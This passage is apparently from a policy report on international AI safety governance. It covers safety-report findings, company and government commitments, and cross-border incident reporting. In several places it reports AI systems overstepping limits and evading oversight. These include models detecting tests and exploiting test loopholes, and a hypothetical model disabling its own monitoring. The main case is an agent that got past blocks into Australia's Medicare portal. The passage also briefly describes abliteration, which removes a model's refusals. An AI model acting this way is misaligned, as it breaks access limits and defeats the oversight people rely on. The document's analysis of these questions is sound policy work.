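A team of more than 30 people writes the report. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and a combined draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated the panel's members. The writers decide which comments to accept, and they make no policy recommendations. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), Australia's panel member for the November 2025 update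 was Liming Zhu of the national science agency, and four Australian organisations also contributed.

Governments have far more control over the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change than over the AI report, because they approve the panel's summaries for policymakers line by line. The AI report doesn't need that approval, so its writers can work faster and no government can strike out a finding it dislikes. But a government can nominate an adviser and then ignore the report.

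Backing the report is a fairly light commitment. China, India, Japan, Kenya, Brazil and Saudi Arabia are among the 29 countries, but the panel gave only technical feedback, and the text does not necessarily reflect any government's views. The United States backed the 2025 edition and commented on drafts of the 2026 one, but declined to back the final version and gave no public reason.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues conclude that current systems lack the abilities to escape human control with no clear way for people to regain it, but that these systems are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Researchers still understand little of how models work inside, and tests before release don't reliably predict behaviour in use. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. Bengio and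 colleagues recommend layering several safeguards, since each of them can fail.

The report covers only evidence published before December 2025, so it is already dated and misses the Mythos 5 incident in AISI's cyber tests. That incident was far from the permanent loss of control that the report describes, but readers would want evidence of this kind. Two shorter updates between the first and second editions were meant to reduce this problem. The second edition was also narrowed to risks at the frontier of AI, partly to complement the work of the UN's new scientific panel.

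Many of the same people work on all these efforts. Bengio chairs the report, helped steer both Singapore documents and sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. Sören Mindermann helped write both Singapore documents and advised Bengio on the report. This overlap keeps the work consistent, but it also makes agreement between the documents weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

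### Which research can rivals share?

In the 2026 Consensus, Bengio and colleagues argue that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often puts the parties at little or no competitive disadvantage. One way to test that claim is to check the research against four risks of working with a rival state, which Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues identify in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). The research could make the most advanced AI more capable everywhere, or help the rival more than the state itself. It could expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid. It could also give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

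The table applies these criteria to two of the areas they examine. Shared protocols are written procedures, such as an agreed outline for companies' safety plans.

| Risk | Shared protocols | Joint evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| More capable AI everywhere | Low, because they record existing knowledge | Low, though developers may compete for a higher score |
| A bigger gain for the rival | Low, if both sides already know the content | Real, because ways to bring out a model's full ability can also improve it |
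| Exposure of secrets | Low, if they avoid national security | High for hacking or weapons, low for bias or false statements |
| A chance to do harm | Little directly, though states may bend standards to favour their own companies | Small for a shared set of questions, larger if testers need access to models and systems |

Countries can share protocols fairly easily. Evaluations are harder to share, mainly because of elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A tester who shares such a technique with a rival may help the rival improve its models as well as its tests. A precise measure of a dangerous ability can also guide someone who is trying to build it.

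Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could still work together on some evaluations without revealing much, for example by studying how to keep test questions out of training data or by testing for false and biased answers. The paper also rates verification research as easier to share and joint infrastructure as harder. Chinese and Western scientists meeting in unofficial dialogues have also recommended work on verification.

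The paper weighs the risks of cooperation but not its benefits. This omission matters for protocols, which are safe to share largely because they contain nothing new, and so can't solve an open problem in alignment. The claim that safety research is safe to share is hardest to defend for methods of aligning models, which are not among the paper's four areas.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of alignment research that also raises capability. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers then train the first model to earn high scores from the second. The method makes a model better at doing what users want, which is part of alignment and also much of what customers pay for. Sharing an improvement to it could therefore raise capability everywhere and help a lagging rival catch up. Silverstein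 and Ganguli's project raises the same difficulty, since they will also examine whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. An army is also more likely to use a model it can trust to follow orders.

One reply is that a country can be safer when its rival's technology is safer. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations with the Soviet Union. This made Soviet weapons safer to keep, but also reduced the danger of an accidental war. Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing firms gives this reply some support, because faster progress on safety widened the conditions under which both would hold back. However, the early nuclear safety devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Alignment methods are often part of how a model is made, so they are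 harder to separate from its other abilities.

The reply is more convincing for research on detecting bad behaviour. A way to tell whether a model has recognised a test would do little to make the model better at hacking or chemistry. For methods that make models more obedient, the case for sharing depends on how much they also make models more capable, and a government could reasonably refuse. Keeping a method secret would achieve little if researchers have already published it. American and Chinese researchers also work together without any agreement between their governments. China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-author.

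### When does a model count as aligned?

As of early December 2026, no international framework sets a shared standard for when a model counts as aligned. Both Singapore documents define alignment as making AI meet "intended behaviour, goals, and values", but only for use within their own text. The definition also leaves open whose intentions count. A user may want help with a tax return, the developer may want to avoid a lawsuit, and a government may want the model to report fraud.

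Testers would struggle to apply even an agreed definition. When Apollo Research, a testing organisation, examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model often expressed awareness that it was being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that Apollo concluded its evaluations couldn't provide reliable evidence of the model's actual alignment. The Network's guide to good practice leaves out tests of how a model tends to behave, so it doesn't help with this problem.

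Governments may find it easier to agree on what a model must never do. The 2026 Consensus calls for research on abilities and tendencies that undermine human control, with clear red lines. Two governments with very different values could both block the release of a model that had switched off its own monitoring during a test. They would still need a test that catches a model that leaves the monitoring on only when it detects signs that someone is watching.

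## What have governments and companies promised in joint declarations, and have they kept their word?

Governments have mostly kept their promises to hold more talks, share scientific evidence and set up testing bodies, but they missed the one deadline they set for agreeing on limits for dangerous models. The companies' record is mixed. Of the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, ten had published a safety framework by March 2025, but few made clear when they would stop developing a model. Two texts from autumn 2026, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models and the Paris Declaration, include some promises that outsiders could check, but neither sets a deadline.

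| Text | Main promise or demand | Signatories | Notable absentees | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Identify shared risks and develop national policies | 28 countries and the EU | Russia | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Identify thresholds for severe risk | 27 countries and the EU | China | Proposals before the Paris summit |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | Set thresholds and stop if risks can't be kept below them | 16 companies, later 20 | DeepSeek, Alibaba | A published framework by the Paris summit |
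| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Make AI open, inclusive, safe and sustainable | 58 states | United States, Britain | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Spread the benefits of AI through voluntary projects | 88 countries and international organisations | No leading AI power | None |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Test models before release, coordinate standards, explore a new institution | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India | None |
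| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Build a common evaluation framework, publish findings, be able to shut models down | Nine governments, nine companies | United States, China, Germany, Google, Meta | None |

### What governments promised at the summits

The Bletchley signatories agreed to identify shared risks and to develop their own policies in response, a promise so broad that almost any later activity would count as keeping it. They went on to produce a joint scientific report and hold more summits, and at Seoul some of them agreed to form what became the Network.

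At Bletchley, a smaller group of governments, without China, also made a less famous but more demanding agreement with leading developers that governments should help test new models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only major developer to have given Britain's AI Safety Institute anything close to pre-release access. The first joint British and American report on an unreleased model came out that November, a year after the agreement.

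At Seoul, ministers agreed to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards, and aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. China took part in the talks but did not sign. Governments had not agreed on shared thresholds by the Paris summit in February 2025, and they still have none. France had changed the event's focus, calling it the AI Action Summit and giving much of the programme to investment, jobs and AI in the public interest.

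China and India signed the Paris summit's statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Britain said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. The US vice-president, J. D. Vance, warned against excessive regulation at the summit.

A year later in New Delhi, the United States, Britain and China all signed the declaration. It was easier to sign because it consists of voluntary projects and doesn't limit any model. Several companies separately committed there to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. Kenya or India could gain a lot from better language tests, but these commitments don't address what a company should do with a dangerous model.

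### The Seoul commitments

The companies' promises at Seoul went further than anything governments have promised one another. Each company agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. It also agreed to explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of what would cross them, and describe its safeguards and what it would do if a model reached a threshold. If it could not keep the risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also made commitments on investment in safety, internal accountability, public reporting and the role of outsiders.

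Suppose a developer is worried about biological weapons. In a trial, 10 of 100 novices write a workable plan for growing a dangerous virus using only the internet, and 35 of 100 do so with the model's help. The developer has set its threshold at 20. It adds filters and repeats the trial, and the number with the model's help falls to 14, so the developer can release the model. If the best available filters had brought the number down only to 24, the developer would have to keep the model off the market.

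The developer makes nearly every judgement in this example. It picks the number 20, designs the trial and decides how hard the novices should try to get past the filters. It could raise the threshold to 25 after seeing the results, because the companies never promised to keep their thresholds fixed. They agreed to seek input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate", but no outsider has a veto.

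The promise not to develop a model is harder to apply than the promise not to deploy one. A company usually finds out what a model can do by testing it, and by then it has trained at least part of the model. To keep the promise not to develop, it would have to test the model at intervals during training or forecast its abilities, and be willing to abandon a very expensive run. The companies agreed to assess risks before and during training, but only "as appropriate".

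### Who published a framework, and how good were they?

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve frameworks published by March 2025. Ten came from the 16 companies that signed at the Seoul summit, and two from Magic and Nvidia, which were among four companies that joined later. The other eight of the 20 signatories had no framework on the list, including Mistral, France's leading developer, and Zhipu, the only Chinese company to sign at the summit.

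xAI met the deadline only in a loose sense. It published a draft on the day the Paris summit opened and said a final version would follow within three months. It missed that date and published the final version in August 2025, and no government or fellow signatory penalised it.

A published framework can still be weak. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research group SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so much of the shortfall came from companies not doing what a competitor already did.

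Companies most often fell short on the central Seoul promise. They generally did not say in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or specify the level of ability at which they would pause development. A developer could fairly reply that a 35% score looks worse than it is because AI developers lack the decades of failure data that nuclear engineers have. That excuses the missing probabilities better than the missing conditions for a pause. The study also scored documents rather than conduct, so a company may be more or less careful in practice than its written framework.

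The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, used a broader test. In the summer 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, expert reviewers graded seven companies on their policies and conduct. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of very advanced AI.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians wrote that this violated the Seoul commitments, which Google had signed. Google said it was honouring them. Both positions are arguable, since the companies promised public transparency but didn't say it had to come on the day of release.

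### What happened when a promise became costly

Two leading companies have since loosened the commitments that would put them at the greatest disadvantage in a race. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework so that it could reduce its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision, and still keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

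Anthropic's change was larger. Its earlier policy committed it to pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, but TIME reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company also promised regular public reports on the risks of its models, which gives outsiders more to examine than before.

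Anthropic argued, as in the stag hunt, that stopping alone would achieve little if less careful companies carried on. That may well be correct, but it is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which has no exception for a company that is behind. The episode also shows why a company's own promise to stop is fragile, because the company has the strongest reason to rewrite the promise when competition is most intense, which is also when the promise is most likely to be needed.

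### The Hiroshima process

Under Japan's presidency in 2023, the Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies began the Hiroshima AI process, which led that October to a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its eleven actions include testing for risks before and after release, reporting a model's capabilities and limits, protecting it from theft and labelling AI-generated content. Under the accompanying text, organisations should not build systems that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights, but they are not asked to set thresholds.

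The OECD runs the reporting system, in which organisations fill in a common questionnaire on topics such as how they identify risks, secure their systems, govern themselves, deal with incidents and label content. The OECD publishes the answers, and organisations should update them every year. The system opened in February 2025, and the first reports were due that April.

Twenty organisations had filed by the OECD's first analysis in September 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Japanese telecoms and technology companies that don't build frontier models. Meta and xAI had not filed. The OECD found that tools for labelling AI-generated content were still at an early stage, although labelling was one of the eleven actions.

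Because every developer answers the same questions, readers can compare these reports more easily than the Seoul frameworks, which each company designs for itself. But the OECD doesn't verify the answers. If a developer reports that it tests its models by attacking them before release, a reader can't tell whether the testers had two days or two months. An outsider can check only whether a company filed a report, whether it updated the report, and whether its answers match what it has said elsewhere.

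In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and research. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed guide to score what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%, which suggests that companies leave out relevant information when they choose what to disclose.

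Companies scored an average of 17% on protecting model weights from theft. Eleven scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of protection, so a company with excellent security could score zero if it kept that security private. Companies can reasonably keep the details of their security secret, but that doesn't justify failing to say whether an outside firm has inspected it.

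### The Call for Control, clause by clause

The next major declaration came from governments that mostly don't have leading AI developers of their own. Norway's prime minister and Finland's president organised it. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the official launch list of 22 names, dated 21 September. The names represent 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) also gives the number of countries as 20. The Call stayed open for endorsement, and by the next day Stanciuc reported 21 countries, based on the Dutch government's version.

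In France, a headline in Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* called the country a non-signatory. The signatories include Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and the Nordic countries. Half the members of the Network also signed: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU (through the Commission).

The signatories made three demands, each aimed at a different group.

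**Companies should develop transparent safety protocols.** These should include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to judge the risks. An outsider could check whether a protocol is public, and an evaluator could confirm that a test took place. But "mandatory" is an odd word in a request to companies, because only a government can make a test compulsory. The signatories did not promise to make testing compulsory, and no company signed. They also didn't define sufficient access, so a developer could offer a week with a filtered version of the model and claim that was sufficient.

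**Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and be more open.** This includes sharing reports of serious incidents and ensuring that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. The signatories could do this themselves. An outsider could check whether two of them had adopted the same standard, or whether a Kenyan laboratory had received access to a model, but without a date or a minimum, nobody could show that the signatories had failed.

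**UN member states should explore creating an international institution** to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. States could keep a promise to explore this by holding a single meeting. The demand also depends on agreed thresholds, which the Seoul ministers aimed to propose by February 2025 but never produced.

Brakel (2026) responded to the Call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute in *We must pressure AI companies*. The response urged pressure on companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build more capable AI. The leaders had not mentioned this danger in the Call.

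### The Paris Declaration, clause by clause

Seven weeks later, President Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, some in Paris and some by video, and this time companies signed too. The published lists of signatories again differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, names nine of each. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, while Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, was no longer listed. The nine companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

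Only five of the nine governments had been on the Call's launch list. Germany, Spain, Singapore and Kenya signed the Call but not the declaration, while Britain, France and Japan signed only the declaration. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part without signing, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), and Google and Meta were not on the list. Some companies that signed, such as the video firm Synthesia, don't make frontier models.

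| Clause | Who is bound | Wording | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common framework for evaluation and risk management | All signatories | "Committed to establishing" | Only whether one appears |
| Non-sensitive test findings in a standard format, and a public repository | All signatories | "Agree" | Yes |
| Compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | All signatories | "Commit" | Yes, where such standards exist |
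| Clear legal responsibility for large-scale damage, including across borders | Governments | "Recognize the need" | No |
| Disclosure of capabilities, limits and known risks | Developers | "Commit" | Whether they publish, but not whether they leave things out |
| Support for independent evaluation | Developers | "Commit", where appropriate | Barely |
| Ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use | Developers | "Commit" | Only from inside the company |
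| The danger of people removing safeguards | Developers | "Acknowledge" | No |
| Continuous monitoring, internal attacks on models, protection for researchers who report problems | Developers | "Recognize the importance" | Partly, if staff speak up |
| Sharing information on incidents | All signatories | "Committed", but only "exploring" a new mechanism | Partly |
| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Governments | "Commit" | Yes |

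The promise to publish findings is the most useful for other countries. If OpenAI and Anthropic reported their hacking tests in the same format, a ministry in Sierra Leone could compare the results without running its own tests. Anyone will be able to see whether the repository exists and what is in it. The signatories still have to agree on the format, and the Network has left open how flexible a report template should be. They also have to decide who judges which findings are sensitive, since a company could call an embarrassing result sensitive.

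Compliance with national standards means something different in each country. A developer selling in the EU has binding duties there. The United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are based, has no compulsory federal safety standard for frontier models, so the companies promised to follow rules that mostly don't exist yet. If Congress passed such rules, the companies would have to follow them regardless of the promise.

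Developers also heavily qualified their support for independent evaluation. They supported it where it is appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets an outside group test its models can therefore keep the promise without changing what it does.

The new shutdown clause requires developers to be able to restrict, pause or shut down models within their control, including those used internally, where governments have few rules. An auditor could test this by asking a company to stop a training run or cut off an internal agent, and timing how long it takes. But the companies haven't promised to shut models down under any particular conditions. At Seoul, they had promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't contain, and the Paris text has no equivalent. The clause also doesn't cover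 copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

This limit explains the cautious sentence on removing safeguards. It mentions abliteration, a technique that stops a model from refusing requests by finding and suppressing the internal pattern associated with refusal. Hugging Face hosts many open-weight models and Mistral publishes its own, so both had a reason to resist a stronger promise. The developers acknowledged the risk and the importance of addressing it, alongside the benefits of open development.

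In the text that the Dutch government published, and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories want immediate results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. Canada's version of the declaration has the same sentence without "verification". Canada may have missed a late addition, but a declaration that depends entirely on reputation should have one agreed text.

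CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration was weak. Stanciuc's report also notes that the signatories set no shared risk limits. SaferAI and Yoshua Bengio's LawZero endorsed the declaration, even though SaferAI's researchers had given company frameworks low scores. The criticism and the endorsements are compatible, because even a weak promise to publish comparable results is useful if the signatories keep it.

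### Did the promises change what companies do?

The timing of the Seoul frameworks is the best evidence that the declarations changed what companies did. Before the Seoul summit, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published anything similar, and DeepMind had done so just days earlier. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42, Cohere and xAI all published theirs in early February 2025, just before the deadline or on the day the Paris summit opened. Six companies would not have published within about a week of each other by coincidence. Some would probably have written a framework eventually, but the deadline at least made them do it sooner.

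The frameworks also gave lawmakers a starting point. California's 2025 law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the EU's Code of Practice has much the same provisions. A government can more easily require a document that companies already produce, and companies find it harder to argue that the requirement is impossible to meet.

Thresholds have also affected how companies release products. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons. That July, OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT Agent over biological risks. However, both companies had written their first frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul commitments, so those commitments may not have prompted these decisions.

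Sceptics can point to the same two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, to argue that firms promised what they already did. Both had little to add after Seoul, and both changed their own rules when those rules risked slowing them down relative to competitors. The Paris wording on existing practices strengthens this suspicion. Companies unwilling to publish could also sign and do nothing, as several did, without any obvious loss.

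The sceptics have the better case on promises to stop. No signatory has publicly cancelled a model because it couldn't keep the risks below a threshold. The safeguards may always have been good enough, or companies may have set thresholds they expected to meet. Outsiders can't tell which, since few frameworks state the thresholds precisely. The promises to publish clearly worked, particularly when they came with a date and a specific document to produce.

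### Principles and dates still to come

The newest text is a set of ten principles that a British charity published on 4 December 2026, following a September meeting hosted by King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) quotes them as saying that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and reports that they call for humans to always control it. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) states that the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system.

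It is unclear whether companies signed the UK's latest AI safety pledges. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites a BBC report that lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories, while the Ditchley Foundation refers only to participants who contributed. Google and Nvidia at least took part, though neither signed in Paris. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants firmer commitments and plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of major economies to negotiate a global agreement for the group's Manchester summit in November 2027.

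The September accord between the White House and technology companies now has deadlines, according to LaCasse, who cites the news site Semafor. Developers should set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. No penalty for missing these deadlines is known. The partnerships will be the easiest part to check, because the outside evaluators can confirm that they exist.

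## How do countries warn one another about AI incidents?

Countries usually learn about an AI incident abroad from the company responsible or from the press. As of early December 2026, the EU can require a foreign developer to report a serious incident, but no shared system passes such reports on to every country at risk. The United States and China have agreed on a channel between themselves, and the signatories of the Paris Declaration want rapid alerts but have not settled how to send them. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, the company told no one in Australia for 83 days.

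### What a warning system has to settle

Suppose an agent built by an American company and running in an Irish data centre breaks into a hospital's booking system in Brazil. Someone has to decide how severe this is, and whether it counts as an incident at all if no patient was harmed. The company could report it to the American, Irish or Brazilian government, or to the hospital. A report sent within a day may be mostly guesswork, but waiting a month may be too late to protect the next hospital. The report needs enough detail for others to protect themselves, but a full account of the attack would help a criminal repeat it. Brazil also needs someone to read the report and act on it.

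How quickly an incident report should arrive and what it should contain depend on what the reporting system is for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists this purpose as one of seven design dimensions. Engineers who want to learn from mistakes can wait a month for a full account and don't need the company's name. A government that needs a warning wants a short message within hours, even if half of it turns out to be wrong, and wants to know which model was involved.

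### What counts, and how bad is it?

The OECD has proposed definitions that countries could share. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) distinguishes incidents, in which AI causes harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. The table applies these terms to a hypothetical agent at a water company.

| OECD term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Could plausibly lead to an incident; includes near misses | The agent tries to shut off a pump, but staff stop it |
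| Serious hazard | Could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster | It gains control of water treatment, but staff stop it |
| Incident | Causes harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | It shuts off a pump and 200 homes lose water for an hour |
| Serious incident | Causes death or serious harm of these kinds | It alters the treatment and several people fall gravely ill |
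| Disaster | Disrupts a society and may exceed its capacity to cope | A city has no safe water for weeks |

Damage to infrastructure counts as serious only if the disruption is "serious and irreversible", a phrase also used in the EU's AI Act. Engineers can reverse a week-long power cut, so it would count only if it also caused another kind of serious harm. Perset and Aranda leave each country to judge seriousness for itself, so Canada might send an alert about an event that Japan would not report.

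The scale also ranks events by harm, which works better for faulty products than for misaligned agents. An agent that escapes its test environment and conceals what it did, without hurting anyone, is only a hazard, even though other developers would badly want to know about it. It could count as a serious hazard, but the word "plausibly" leaves its developer much room to decide otherwise.

### The existing rules

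The OECD followed its definitions with a standard reporting form. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 items, seven of them mandatory, cut down from 88 in four existing resources, including a database of product recalls. Countries can use the form alongside their own rules, and it would let a Korean official compare a Brazilian report with a Korean one.

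| Rule | What it covers | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definitions and form | Incidents and hazards | None | Whoever adopts the form; the OECD plans to take public submissions |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | "Without undue delay" in the Act; under the Code, 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
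| California's frontier AI law, 2025 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |

The EU's deadlines start when a company learns that its model was involved in an incident. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

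California's definition is much narrower. It covers death or injury from a loss of control or from tampering with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The last category is unusual because it doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

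The EU's rule is the most likely to result in a confidential report crossing a border, since most of the companies it covers are American. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it, but it doesn't have to. California's emergency office may forward a report to the federal government, but the state's law has no procedure for notifying foreign governments. Anyone can read the OECD's public incident monitor, but in 2025 it drew its cases from news reports, so a government was unlikely to learn of an incident there before it appeared in the press.

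### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI researchers gave an internal model a question about public spending on medicine, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). Early the next morning, Australian time, the model got past a series of blocks into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and read files that were not public. Neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that it reached anyone's personal records.

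Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct how the warning reached Australian officials. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September.

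The next table counts each deadline from 12 August, although OpenAI may have known earlier.

| Deadline | Due date | Would it have applied? | Who would have heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD: none | None | The definitions may fit, but they bind nobody | Nobody in particular |
| California: 24 hours | 13 August | No; nobody was in imminent danger | A suitable authority |
| EU: 2 days | 14 August | No; there was no irreversible disruption | AI Office |
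| EU: 5 days | 17 August | Doubtful | AI Office |
| EU: 10 days | 22 August | No; nobody died | AI Office |
| EU: 15 days | 27 August | Doubtful; no serious harm is known | AI Office |
| California: 15 days | 27 August | Probably not; nobody was hurt | Office of Emergency Services |

The five-day rule fits best, because the Code counts cyberattacks as serious breaches. But the model was internal and the damage was in Australia, so OpenAI could argue that the Act didn't apply. Even if it did, the report would have gone to the EU. OpenAI could probably have followed every rule in the table without telling the Australian government.

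The five-day rule would also have cut only 24 of the 92 days between the breach and the news reaching the prime minister's office. OpenAI had recorded the breach by day 54 but didn't send its email until 29 days later, and the news then took nine days to get through the Australian government. To shorten the first 54 days, companies would have to check what their agents do online much sooner. A deadline that starts only on discovery gives them a slight reason not to look. Cybersecurity laws often require the attacked organisation to report, which wouldn't have helped here because Services Australia didn't know about the breach.

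OpenAI apologised on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company admits that it should have handled its response better and offers to help work out how developers and governments disclose such events. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of the disclosure inadequate. It recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting, with time limits, of misaligned behaviour as well as hacking by agents.

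Albanese went further on 10 November, announcing compulsory breach reporting, independent checks of frontier models and a new regulator, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The government plans to legislate in 2027. Under such a law, it could receive a warning directly from an American company instead of waiting for the US government to pass it on.

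### Rapid alerts and cybersecurity teams

The Paris Declaration calls rapid alert systems "essential" and says they should build on existing arrangements, including those for cybersecurity. The text published by the Dutch government covers warnings among governments, among companies, and between the two. It also covers "AI control incidents" and early signs of serious harm, so a warning could concern an AI agent that escaped control but did no damage.

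Governments could add AI incidents to existing cybersecurity warning channels far sooner than they could negotiate a new institution. National cybersecurity response teams already exchange warnings, and they label each message to show how widely the recipient may share it. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, organisations in important sectors send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours. If the incident affects other member states, the national authorities inform them too.

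The Medicare breach exposed a weakness in this plan. OpenAI's email was about a security vulnerability, so the agency's cyber staff checked it and started repairs, as they normally would. The review by PM&C found that Australia's procedures suited malicious attacks but were not designed to identify a new kind of incident, so officials were slow to consider the wider implications. Repairing the portal protects it, but the agent's developer still has a model that treats a refusal as an obstacle, and other developers may have one too. A cybersecurity team would need to pass that part of the warning to an AI safety institute. Adding a question to the form about whether the system went beyond its instructions might be enough to prompt this.

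The Paris plan has no reporting deadline, severity scale or list of contacts. Australia did not sign the declaration. OpenAI did, so its promise to share information would cover another breach like this one, but the declaration doesn't specify whom OpenAI should contact.

Company leaders have asked for something firmer. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, within a day of Albanese's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for rapid reporting and secure channels to governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed notification for incidents "significant to global security". States might accept that narrower duty more readily, but it probably would not have covered the Medicare breach. Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of an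 incident. Without one, companies and governments could each decide for themselves what is significant.

### What nuclear accidents can teach

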